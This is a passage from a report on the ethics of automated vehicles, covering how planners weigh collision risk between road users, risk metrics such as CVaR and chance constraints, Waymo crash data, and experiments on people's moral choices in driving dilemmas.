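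Across 683 scenarios, the collective planner accepted 7.5 to 8.7% more risk to the car than the egoistic one and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk because it shifted so much onto the car. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at a low, medium or high level, and these drivers never reacted. Part of the reduction is also in the risk other people would estimate. A car that behaves predictably lowers that estimate even if the true chance of a crash stays the same, so this part of the reduction may be valuable without meaning fewer injuries.

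The two kinds of risk add another unknown for anyone inferring values from driving. If one car waits at the junction and another goes, the waiting car's planner may give more weight to the approaching driver's safety, or it may only treat the driver as not having seen the car.

### What the European and German experts recommend

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), written by 14 experts appointed by the European Commission, treats dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. The group observes that it may be hard to tell when risk management becomes a dilemma. They consider a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car followed the right principles during "the full sequence that led to the crash" and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. They don't prescribe whom the car should hit.

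Two of those principles deal with the distribution of risk. Under the first, automated cars should leave no category of road user, such as pedestrians or motorcyclists, at more risk than conventional driving does. This applies to every new model and software update, so a good average across a fleet isn't enough. Under the second, cars may correct existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of harm for the time they spend on the road, regulators may require cars to slow down near them or leave them more room, even if other people get less room, as long as total harm to those people doesn't rise.

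That last condition rules out the levelling down that Geisslinger and colleagues' equality term can produce. It also limits the shift in the lane example, where moving 24 centimetres away from the cyclist multiplies the driver's risk by √5, or about 2.2. If human drivers keep to the middle and every encounter is like this one, an automated car may move the full 24 centimetres only if its chance of hitting somebody at any given distance is at most 1/√5, or about 45%, of a human driver's, so a car that is barely safer than a human has to stay close to the middle.

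The German transport minister's commission took a stricter view of equality in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). It prohibited any distinction by age, sex or physical condition when an accident is unavoidable, and it rejected offsetting one victim against another. It also concluded that programmers can't standardise genuine dilemmas, because these depend too much on the particular situation. Yet it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justified, because a programmer, unlike the bystander in a trolley case, doesn't know who the victims will be. The commission argued that if such programming lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in the interest of even those who later come to harm. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone although it injures a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

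A car that moves away from cyclists and towards drivers doesn't lower everyone's risk equally. But the commission also wanted cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which favours giving cyclists more room. It didn't say how much more room a car may give them if that raises someone else's risk.

### What crash records reveal

The fleet with the most published data is Waymo's, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These are its figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

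| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Two vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Two vehicles, side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |

No group in the table fared worse with Waymo than with human drivers, and the three most vulnerable groups all fared far better. Crashes involving those three groups make up about 20% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and 13% of Waymo's. The fleet as a whole therefore seems to meet the European group's first condition, although the condition applies to each software version and Waymo pools the data from all of them.

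There are too few crashes to conclude from the 93% and 86% reductions that Waymo's software gives pedestrians more weight than cyclists. Even if the figures for human drivers were exact, chance alone would leave the true reduction between about 85 and 97% for pedestrians and between 74 and 94% for cyclists. Waymo has also driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. It counts each crash by its worst injury, so the totals don't show how many people were hurt, or which ones.

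Waymo's airbag data give more reason to suspect a selfish planner. Crashes in which the Waymo car's own airbags went off were 95% rarer than with human drivers, but crashes in which any vehicle's airbags went off were only 82% rarer. Subtracting the first group from the second shows that crashes in which only another vehicle's airbags went off were about 56% rarer. This pattern could also arise if other drivers ran into the back of a careful Waymo car, since the striking car's front airbags are more likely to go off. Front-to-rear crashes account for 34 of Waymo's roughly 80 airbag crashes, but Waymo publishes no data on fault, so its figures can't confirm this explanation.

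The main difficulty is that lower risk for everyone doesn't show how the planner weighs one person's risk against another's. Better sensors and faster reactions protect pedestrians whatever weight the software gives them. In the lane example they lower p₀, which doesn't appear in the formula for the car's position. Two fleets could have the same excellent record with pedestrians even if one weighted pedestrians five times as heavily as drivers and the other weighted them equally. The gaps the cars leave on each side would distinguish the fleets much sooner than crashes would, because a car passes between two road users many times a day, while Waymo had seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles. An outside researcher would need those distances and the car's estimates of what each person was about to do, but Waymo's crash data include neither.

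### The trolley in the weights

All this may look like a trolley problem spread over many passes. Somebody still has to choose h₁ and h₂, and in the example above, a planner with a 5 to 1 weighting hits about five fewer cyclists and twelve more drivers per billion passes. That is still a moral choice when the collisions are spread over a fleet. No setting is neutral, either. A planner that treats everybody as an identical obstacle drives down the middle, and if a collision would hurt the cyclist five times as badly as the driver, the cyclist bears five times the expected harm.

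The moral question remains, as the objection says and Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge, but it has changed in ways that matter to the people on the road. The car can lower the risk on both sides by slowing down, and nobody is singled out in advance. By the weights in the example, someone who splits their time equally between cycling and driving would bear 25% less expected harm under the 5 to 1 rule than if cars kept to the middle. Someone who only drives would bear more than twice as much as if cars kept to the middle. The German commission's argument from everyone's interest therefore fails for that person, and the rule needs some other defence, such as the European group's concern for existing inequality.

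The weights also combine how badly a collision would injure a person with how much an injury to that person counts, two factors that a dilemma test separates. A planner that values everybody equally can still give the cyclist more room, because cyclists are easier to hurt. The European group makes this point about its own proposal, which it says does not value cyclists' safety more highly.

Weights based purely on injury can still be unfair. Goodall imagines a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the car minimises harm, it will always hit the one with the helmet. The same rule would also affect ordinary traffic. If a helmet halved the harm, the car in the lane example would pass 10 centimetres closer to the helmeted rider than if it kept to the middle. Over many trips, this would reduce the protection the helmet provides.

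Separating injury from value also shows that the answer to a dilemma may put the weights in the wrong order. Goodall cites figures that make a 70-year-old three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old. Suppose a controller may use age, which the German commission's rules forbid in unavoidable accidents, and counts a young person's death as twice as bad as an old person's. In a dilemma where either would certainly die, it spares the young person, as most players of the Moral Machine did. When the car drives between the same two people on the road, the old person's weight is three times as high for frailty and half as high for age, or 1.5 times the young person's overall. The car therefore passes six centimetres closer to the young person than it would if it drove through the middle of the gap.

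## How risk adds up over time

In the lane example, the risk metric was the average harm, weighted by probability. Two controllers with identical harm weights can drive quite differently if they use different risk metrics.

### Five risk metrics

Suppose slowing down for a parked van delays a car by exactly 1 second. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 1% chance that somebody steps out and it has to brake hard, which its software scores as a 50-second delay. Otherwise, keeping its speed has no penalty.

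| Risk metric | What it measures | Slow down | Keep speed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | the average, weighted by probability | 1 | 0.5 | keep speed |
| Value at risk (VaR), 5% | the lowest figure that the cost has at most a 5% chance of exceeding | 1 | 0 | keep speed |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), 5% | the average over the worst 5% of outcomes | 1 | 10 | slow down |
| Mean-variance | the average plus a multiple of the variance (here, 1) | 1 | 25.25 | slow down |
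| Worst case | the highest possible cost | 1 | 50 | slow down |

The CVaR is 10 seconds because the worst 5% of outcomes consists of a 1% chance of losing 50 seconds and a 4% chance of losing nothing, and 0.01 × 50 / 0.05 = 10.

All five metrics give 1 for slowing down because its outcome is certain, so its average equals its worst case and its variance is zero. In a dilemma test where both options have certain outcomes, the controller picks the one with the lower cost whichever metric it uses, whereas what the car does at the van depends on the metric.

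Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, find both the expected cost and the worst case unsatisfactory as measures of risk. Few passengers would be reassured that their car doesn't crash on average, and a car that considered only the worst case would never drive. CVaR equals the expected cost when it averages over all outcomes, and approaches the worst case as it averages over a smaller percentage of the worst outcomes. A controller that averaged over the worst 60% would give keeping its speed a score of 0.83 and wouldn't slow down. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, recommend metrics of this type for robots such as one searching a disaster site, which may find no acceptable route if it plans for the worst case and may get stuck if it plans for the average.

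### Axioms for a robot's deposit

To decide which metrics are reasonable, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that demands a deposit before anybody may operate a robot. The deposit, ρ(Z), has to cover the robot's uncertain costs, Z, in money. They propose six axioms:

1. Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
2. Translation invariance: adding a certain cost c raises the deposit by c.
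3. Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
4. Subadditivity: two robots together never need a larger deposit than the two separately.
5. Comonotone additivity: if two robots' costs always rise and fall together, running both brings no discount.
6. Law invariance: only the costs and their probabilities matter, not which events produce them.

Expected cost, worst case and CVaR satisfy all six. Mean-variance violates the first. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, four disturbances are equally likely. One controller's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other's are 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the first is never worse and sometimes better. But the first controller's average of 2.5 plus its variance of 1.25 is 3.75, while the second's total is 3.4375. A robot that used this metric would choose the second controller, because its variance is lower by more than its average is higher.

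VaR violates only subadditivity, but it also ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. Suppose one option leads to a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another leads to a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At the 30% level, VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimizes VaR accepts a 20% chance of catastrophe to reduce the middle loss by 0.01. CVaR at the same level is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second. Majumdar and Pavone note that international banking regulators replaced VaR with CVaR in 2014 for measuring market risk.

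VaR, however, is less sensitive than CVaR to errors about rare disasters, which matters in traffic because a car's software has the least data on them. According to *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026), an arbitrarily small error in the probabilities can change CVaR by any amount if it adds a remote chance of a large enough cost, but it hardly changes VaR. Suppose the car's prediction module wrongly adds a one in 10,000 chance of a cost of 100,000 to keeping its speed at the van. The expected cost rises by 10 and the 5% CVaR by 200, but the 5% VaR stays at zero. A car that looks extremely protective of pedestrians may therefore only have a bad estimate of something that almost never happens.

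The axioms also leave out much of what this report means by values. Law invariance implies that if hitting the man and hitting the boy have the same cost, swapping their probabilities doesn't change the measured risk. Any concern about who bears the risk has to come from the harm weights or from a separate term, such as the equality term in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner.

### Plans that look different a moment later

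A car reassesses its plans many times on a single street, and some risk metrics can lead it to switch plans even when nothing unexpected has happened. A time-consistent metric prevents this by requiring that if one plan will be rated no riskier than another at the next step, whatever happens in between, it must also be rated no riskier now.

Majumdar and Pavone use a scenario tree, a diagram that branches at each random event, to show how CVaR fails this test. Their robot accepts a plan if its CVaR over the worst two-thirds of outcomes is zero or less. The plan in their tree is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in both states the robot may reach next.

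A car on a schedule could face the same problem. At the first junction, traffic is equally likely to send it down road A or road B. On road A it will arrive on time. On road B it has a one in three chance of arriving ten minutes late and a two in three chance of arriving ten minutes early. Once the car is on road B, the worst two-thirds of outcomes are half late and half early, so the CVaR is zero. On road A it is also zero. But before the junction, the car has a one in six chance of being late, a one in two chance of being on time and a one in three chance of being early. The early arrivals are now the best third of all outcomes, so the CVaR excludes them and comes to 2.5 minutes late. The car would therefore refuse the trip before the junction, but accept it once it was on either road.

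The reversal can also go the other way. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which a random process moves up or down twice, and the robot incurs a cost of 100 if the two moves differ. The probability of moving up is known only to be either 0.4 or 0.6, and the robot assumes whichever gives the higher expected cost. At the start, both give an expected cost of 48, so the robot prefers this gamble to a sure cost of 50. After the first move, whether up or down, the worse probability gives an expected cost of 60, so the robot would prefer the sure cost of 50. A test of such a controller's preference would therefore give opposite results before and after the first move.

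A limit on variance can make a robot waste money. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) describes a plan that costs 0 or 10 in the first stage, with equal probability, and 10 in the second. Its total is therefore 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the robot switches to a second stage that costs 20 instead of 10 whenever the first stage cost nothing. It spends the extra 10 only to meet the limit, by making the total always 20.

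### The nested metric

The standard repair is to assess risk one step at a time, starting from the end. If Z₀ is the cost now and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the costs at later steps, the nested metric is

ρ₀ = Z₀ + ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + …)),

where each ρ assesses the next step's uncertainty from the step before. On the car's trip, the risk is zero on either road, so it is zero at the start as well and the car sets off. In the gamble on two moves, the risk is 60 after either first move, so it is also 60 at the start and the robot takes the sure cost of 50. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this form, and report that under mild conditions every time-consistent metric can be written this way.

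They also admit that nested CVaR is harder to interpret. "The average over the worst 5% of trips" is easy to explain to a regulator, whereas a nested CVaR is a bad-case average of bad-case averages. It also depends on the order in which the car learns things. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a child is behind the van and, if so, a 10% chance that the child runs out, causing a loss of 50. That is still a 1% chance of losing 50, and the ordinary 5% CVaR is still 10. But suppose the car first sees whether a child is there and only then whether the child runs. Once it has seen the child, the chance of losing 50 is 10%, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all losses of 50 and the nested risk is 50. Before that, there is a 10% chance of reaching this state, so the nested risk is again 50, the same as the worst case. If slowing down meant losing 20 seconds, a controller using the ordinary metric would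 keep its speed and one using the nested metric would slow down.

Shorter time steps make this worse. Suppose costs fluctuate randomly and independently around zero, and their total over a second has a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary 5% CVaR of that total is about 2.1, but the nested CVaR is 9.2 at 20 steps a second and 20.6 at 100, because the standard deviation at each step shrinks only with the square root of the step's length. An engineer can raise the 5% as the steps get shorter, but the percentage then no longer describes any share of actual trips.

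Controllers that minimise expected cost avoid these problems. Shapiro and Li explain that expected cost and worst case are the only metrics satisfying axioms 1 to 4 and 6 whose nested and ordinary versions agree. Anyone who wants a metric between those two has to choose either its nested or its ordinary version.

Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026), in *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk*, take the other option, which they call "resolute" planning. They apply the metric once to the total and then stick to the chosen plan. In their example, a plan that pays for protection first gains 20 in 99% of cases and loses 110 in the other 1%. A plan that skips protection gains 40 in 90% of cases and loses 100 in the other 10%. The second plan has the better average, 26 against 18.7, but over the worst 10% of outcomes the first averages a gain of 7 and the second a loss of 100. Resolute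 planning is easy to interpret, but it is less suited to a car that replans twenty times a second. The car starts afresh each time, so it can't stick to a plan unless its software records what it decided earlier and why.

### One in a million per step

Many planners limit the probability of a collision instead of giving it a cost. Engineers call such a limit a chance constraint. It amounts to a limit on VaR, as Akella and colleagues note, and it too ignores how bad the collision would be. The planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) has a constraint of the form

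P(Cₜ) ≤ 1 − σ for every time step t,

where Cₜ is the event that the robot overlaps an obstacle at step t, and 1 − σ is the highest probability the designer allows.

A per-step limit on collision probability means little unless we know how long a step lasts. Suppose the limit is one in a million, the car is always at the limit, and collisions at different steps are independent. At 10 steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, and the chance of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^36,000, or about 3.5%. At 100 steps a second, it is about 30%. Switching to a computer that runs at the faster rate would therefore raise the permitted hourly risk more than eightfold, even with the same per-step limit.

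Real steps aren't independent. If the car has misjudged its distance from a cyclist, it will probably still be misjudging it a hundredth of a second later. At one extreme, where the same error causes a collision at every step or at none, the risk for the hour is only one in a million. At the other, where a collision at one step excludes collisions at all the others, the risk is 3.6% at 10 steps a second and 36% at 100. The limit per step allows any hourly risk between these extremes. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) criticizes such constraints because they apply to single points of a predicted path and guarantee nothing about the whole path the system actually takes.

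### Limits on a whole path

The simplest way to put an upper bound on the risk of a path is to add up the risks of its steps. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one collision is never more than this sum, whether or not the steps are independent. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this inequality to prove a safety guarantee for entire trajectories. A planner can also start with a total risk limit, such as one in 10,000 for the trip, and divide it among the steps, allowing more risk where the road is narrow.

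The sum never underestimates the risk, but it can be far too high because it counts a single collision again at every step it lasts. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone proved in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) that, for their robots, the sum grows without limit as the planner checks more points along the same path. Treating the points as independent makes the estimate approach 100% instead. In one of their tests, the true collision probability averaged 1%, but adding gave 23% and assuming independence gave 20%.

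A robot that overestimates risk this badly may freeze, as *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) warns. Often the effect is smaller. Janson and colleagues point out that with the bell-shaped errors they assume, moving slightly further from an obstacle greatly reduces the risk, so the robot may only need to leave slightly more room. But overestimating risk can also rule out one side of an obstacle altogether. A car that always passes to the left of the tree may do so because its software adds up risk badly.

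Checking too few points causes the opposite error, because a path can look safe at every checked point and still clip a corner between two of them. Mazouz, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning*, therefore check the whole stretch between sensor readings. Their method catches collisions that other planners miss, but it limits the probability of collision at each instant, not over the whole path.

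Several methods estimate the risk of a path without these errors:

- Janson and colleagues simulate many runs of the same plan and estimate how often the robot hits something. Each run counts once however long the collision lasts. In 2015 planning this way took roughly 5 to 10 seconds, far too long for a car that replans several times a second.
- Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, add up the probability of *entering* a collision during each interval. A path can enter its first collision only once, so nothing counts twice, and the estimate improves as the intervals get shorter.
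- *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) calculates a margin around the planned path that doesn't depend on the number of steps. Two step-by-step methods in the same comparison needed wider margins as the steps got shorter.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, extend the counting of first failures to a system that runs forever. Their controller records whether it has broken its safety limits yet. Let ψₜ be 1 if it breaks them for the first time at step t, and 0 otherwise. The expected values of ψₜ over all steps sum to the probability that it ever breaks them. To keep this sum below a cap, the chance of a first failure has to fall quickly enough over time. In traffic it doesn't, so somebody would have to choose whether to cap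 a car's risk per trip or per hour.

The method also shows that when a limit applies to a whole path, only the first failure counts, so once a robot has broken the limit, the constraint gives it no reason to avoid doing so again. Cordiano and colleagues add that even when each plan respects a limit over its full length, it is hard to say how often a controller that keeps replanning will break the limit in practice.

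A limit can also encourage failure. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, describe a system with two options. One has a cost of 0 and always fails, and the other has a cost of 1 and stays safe half the time. If the designer requires safety in at least 25% of cases, the lowest-cost policy is to toss a coin and choose the failing option on tails. A simulated delivery robot with a required success rate of 60% also gave up on some deliveries to save energy. Schmid and colleagues propose counting only the costs of safe runs, so that failing no longer lowers the cost. Without this change, somebody watching the robot give up might conclude that it places little value on safety, even though the designer's 60% requirement did much to produce that behaviour.

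### Dilemmas with probabilities

Adding probabilities to a dilemma, as in the earlier question about the car's approach speed, would fix part of the problem. But the probability at which slowing down and keeping speed score equally depends on the controller's metric. If hard braking has a cost of 50, that probability is 2% for expected cost and 0.1% for the 5% CVaR. A controller that uses the 5% VaR switches at 5%, and one that uses only the worst-case cost slows down at any probability above zero.

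These answers identify the metric only if the experimenter already knows the cost the controller assigns to hard braking. A controller that minimises expected cost and scores hard braking at 1,000 also has an indifference point of 0.1%, and it would agree with the CVaR controller about every sure delay shorter than 50 seconds. The experimenter could tell them apart by asking whether each would accept a 60-second delay to avoid otherwise certain hard braking. The expected-cost controller would accept the delay, and the CVaR controller would refuse it. Questions with certain outcomes are therefore still useful alongside the new type.

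Such questions still supply probabilities that the software has to estimate on the road, and Janson and colleagues' results show that those estimates can be far off. A controller with a 5% risk limit would accept a path with a stated risk of 1%, but reject the same path on the road if its software estimated the risk at 20%. The question would also have to specify the order in which the car gets information, since that order can change a nested CVaR from 10 to 50.

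The number of vans can also change whether a controller slows down. Over 1,000 vans, the car loses 1,000 seconds by slowing down. If it keeps its speed, it loses 500 on average and, if people step out independently at each van, about 850 on average in the worst 5% of cases. A controller that applies the 5% CVaR to each van separately therefore slows down every time, while one that applies it to the total never does. Over 100 vans, both would slow down, because keeping speed loses about 170 seconds on average in the worst 5% of cases, compared with a certain loss of 100 from slowing down. Pooling many vans makes the total loss more predictable for the cars' operator, but about ten people per 1,000 vans still step out in front of a car that hasn't slowed down.

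## How people's answers change under risk and at the wheel

One proposal is to base a car's harm weights and risk metric on the public's moral views. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) describes a "hybrid" approach that combines ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement. The Moral Machine's millions of answers could supply the intuitions. But people might answer differently if the harm were uncertain, if they were in the car themselves, or if they had to act. Researchers have tested each of these changes.

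### A car between two others

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports an experiment in Germany that used something close to the lane example. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles on a screen and could drag it to any of 99 positions. They learned that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that moving closer to a vehicle made hitting it more likely. Red bars showed the risk on each side. The overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle.

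Krügel and Uhl recruited 4,104 people for the survey and kept the 1,807 who answered two comprehension questions correctly, according to their 2022 preprint. Each participant saw one of 29 situations. The self-driving car was usually empty, but some participants had to imagine riding in it. The cars on either side of it carried between one and five people, and in some versions a cyclist replaced the car on the right.

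On average, people moved the self-driving car away from the fuller of the two other cars. The best-fitting line for its distance from the fuller car, in slider steps, was 50.1 + 2.17r when the self-driving car was empty and 49.8 + 1.62r when participants imagined being on board, where r is the number of people in the fuller car divided by the number in the other. With five people in one car and one in the other, the distance is about 61 steps when the self-driving car is empty and 58 when participants imagine being on board. Software that only avoided collisions would have stayed in the middle, at about 50.

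Individual answers varied widely around these averages. The published fit implies a standard deviation of about 19 steps around the first line, while the average shift was only 11. The average would also have been 61 if a little over a fifth of people had pushed the car as far as it would go and everyone else had left it in the middle. The positions also can't be converted into harm weights, because participants saw the risks as bars without numbers.

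People also gave the fuller car about 3.6 steps less room when it was on the right than when it was on the left, roughly the effect of removing one or two of its passengers. Krügel and Uhl suspect this comes from a German traffic rule that requires drivers to form an emergency lane next to the far left lane. A car trained on these answers would learn that habit along with the concern for passengers.

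Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than they gave a car with one occupant, although the evidence for this was weak. They knew that any collision would kill everyone involved, so cyclists' frailty wasn't the reason. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists might deserve the extra room because they endanger other people less.

### In the passenger seat

People who imagined being on board moved the car about as far as the others did, even though this raised their own risk of dying. They seem to have understood this risk. In a follow-up, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 people where a passenger would be safest with five people on the left and one on the right. The average answer was 49.5, almost exactly the middle. Another 57 people chose between two pictures, and 50 of them picked the safer one.

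This looks quite different from what Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In six online studies, participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others, and wanted other people to buy them. But the participants themselves would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers no matter what. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic when the danger is uncertain. For example, someone may be willing to rescue a child from a burning building if there is a chance of getting out alive.

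That may be true, but the comparison is only suggestive. The 2016 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and answered questions about deaths that were certain to occur, while the German participants moved a slider. Participants in both studies made hypothetical choices and did not actually buy a car or take a risk.

The studies also asked different questions, which could explain much of the contrast. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car *should* drive. People in 2016 also said that cars should sacrifice their passengers, but they were reluctant when they considered which car to buy or ride in. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, reads the 2016 results as showing that people who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred to buy the sacrificing car. The preference reversed when they imagined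 a colleague or family member on board, whereas the passengers in Krügel and Uhl's study were alone.

A person with fixed values could also give both answers. Suppose the collision risks change with distance as in the lane example, with five people on one side and one on the other. An observer who counts every life equally will shift the car in proportion to ln 5. A passenger would die in either collision, so one who counts their own life as w other lives will shift it in proportion to

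ln((5 + w) / (1 + w)).

If w is 1, this is 68% of the observer's shift, and if w is 7, it is 25%. A passenger with a w of 7 would refuse to die for five strangers in a dilemma test but would still give the fuller car more room. In the survey, the slope for people on board was 75% of the observers' slope. That is close to the prediction for a w of 1, but the estimates are imprecise enough to fit any w from zero to about 7 on this model.

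Krügel and Uhl made a second, smaller comparison in which the total number of victims was the same whether or not the participant was on board. Again they found no significant difference between the groups. But neither group showed a clear tendency to move further as the imbalance grew, so the comparison could hardly have detected a difference.

*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) also suggests that risk affects the choice between passengers and pedestrians. When asked to program their own cars to save either five pedestrians or the driver, most people chose the pedestrians, but across four experiments the choice depended on how much risk of injury they perceived.

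### A preference for staying in lane

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) gave 1,638 people explicit probabilities across two studies. In the first, as Kahl describes it, a car suddenly encounters a pedestrian. If it brakes and stays in its lane, it has a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it swerves, it will miss the pedestrian but has a 50% or unknown chance of hitting a bystander.

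More people chose to swerve as the danger to the pedestrian increased. But when the pedestrian and the bystander each faced a 50% risk, so the expected harm was equal, people tended to prefer that the car stay in its lane. If the risk to the bystander was unknown, they preferred that a self-driving car stay in its lane even when it had an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, though they did not apply this standard to human drivers.

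Meder and colleagues also asked how likely a collision with the pedestrian would have to be before the car should swerve. The answer works much like an indifference point. Someone who would swerve only when the pedestrian's risk exceeds 70%, with the bystander's risk at 50%, treats the bystander's death as 1.4 times as bad as the pedestrian's. Some participants answered that the car should never swerve, and this answer was more common for self-driving cars than for human drivers. If they were weighing the two deaths, then at the same 50% risk they would have to treat the bystander's as at least twice as bad. It seems more likely that they had a rule in mind, similar to Davnall's rule of braking in a straight line.

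A preference for cars staying in their lanes makes the answer to a single dilemma ambiguous. If somebody says that a car should carry on towards the elderly man instead of swerving into the boy, they may care more about the boy, or they may just want the car to stay in its lane. The Moral Machine can separate these explanations because it varies who is in the car's path across dilemmas.

### Virtual cars without brakes

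Virtual reality lets people act instead of answering a question. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put 216 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car and analysed the choices of 189. People appeared out of the fog in both lanes, and the driver had four seconds to choose a lane with the arrow keys.

When one lane held one adult and the other held two, four or six, at most 12 of the 189 drivers hit the larger group. Drivers also tended to spare the younger person, even when choosing between a child and a kneeling adult of the same height. An earlier experiment, *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017), also found that drivers spared children more often than adults.

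Most of Faulhaber and colleagues' drivers were willing to drive onto the pavement and hit one person to spare a larger group on the road, which Lawlor expected few people to want. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, report the same willingness from a related study at the same university. Many drivers would also go over a cliff to avoid hitting people. A simple model fitted the results best if it assumed that drivers consistently did so once the other lane held five or more people.

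The virtual car had no brake and travelled at a constant 36 kilometres an hour (10 metres a second), the same speed as the car approaching the man and the boy. The simulator stopped accepting commands 15 metres before the collision because the car could not have completed a later lane change. A real car braking at 6 metres per second squared from that point would have stopped with more than 6 metres to spare, so none of the study's roughly 4,000 trials would have been a dilemma if the car had had a working brake.

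The low speed also affects which choice saves more lives. Some participants remarked that the car was too slow to kill anybody. The fatality curve used for the parked van gives a pedestrian hit at 36 km/h about an 8% chance of dying, so driving into five people would kill 0.4 of them on average. Going over the cliff would presumably kill the driver. Faulhaber and colleagues interpret the drivers' self-sacrifice as an attempt to minimise harm, and it does minimise harm if every collision is fatal. But at 36 km/h, hitting the group would kill fewer people on average, and at least one participant hit the group for that reason.

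More realistic graphics don't solve this problem. Behzadan, Minton and Munir (2018), in *TrolleyMod v1.0*, adapted a detailed driving simulator so that researchers could record people's choices, infer values from them and train cars on those values. The car accelerates automatically, the participant can only swerve left or right, and invisible barriers can ensure that the car hits somebody or something. Krügel and Uhl's slider offers a much finer choice than Faulhaber and colleagues' two lanes, but people set it once and nothing on the screen responds. None of these set-ups lets participants trade time against risk by choosing a speed.

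### What people do when they have to act

Having to act can change people's choices even if the options stay the same. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge case, in which pushing a large man would save five people. Of 20 people who read a description, two said they would push him. Another 20 saw the scene through a headset, and 14 of them pushed him using a joystick. In a second study with 60 people, 10% of the readers said they would push him and 63% of the headset users did.

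The joystick probably didn't cause the difference. When another 40 people answered written dilemmas, those using a joystick gave much the same answers as those using a keyboard. But the virtual scene also included a voice suggesting that the participant could push the man, and people on the track shouting for help. The effect may also depend on the dilemma. Francis and colleagues cite two virtual versions of the ordinary switch case. In one, most people diverted the trolley whether they acted or only judged. In the other, people diverted it more often in virtual reality than on paper.

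Francis and colleagues compared answers and actions from different people, so their results show that average willingness to push changes, but not whether a person's answer predicts what that person will do. Even if everybody became more willing to push, the people who had said yes on paper might still be the most likely to do it. A car designer using the answers could correct for a known shift in the average, but could not correct for it if the answers didn't predict actions at all.

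Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, looked for that link. Students first rated how morally appropriate it was to sacrifice one to save several in ten written dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw a cage with five mice and another with one, both wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock.

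In the laboratory, 84% of the students pressed the button. Of 83 other students who only read about the situation, 66% said they would. The earlier ratings predicted the readers' answers, and each additional unit of the score multiplied their odds of saying they would press by 2.14. For the students in the laboratory, the odds of pressing rose by a factor of 1.35 per unit, an effect that chance could easily explain. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for real behaviour.

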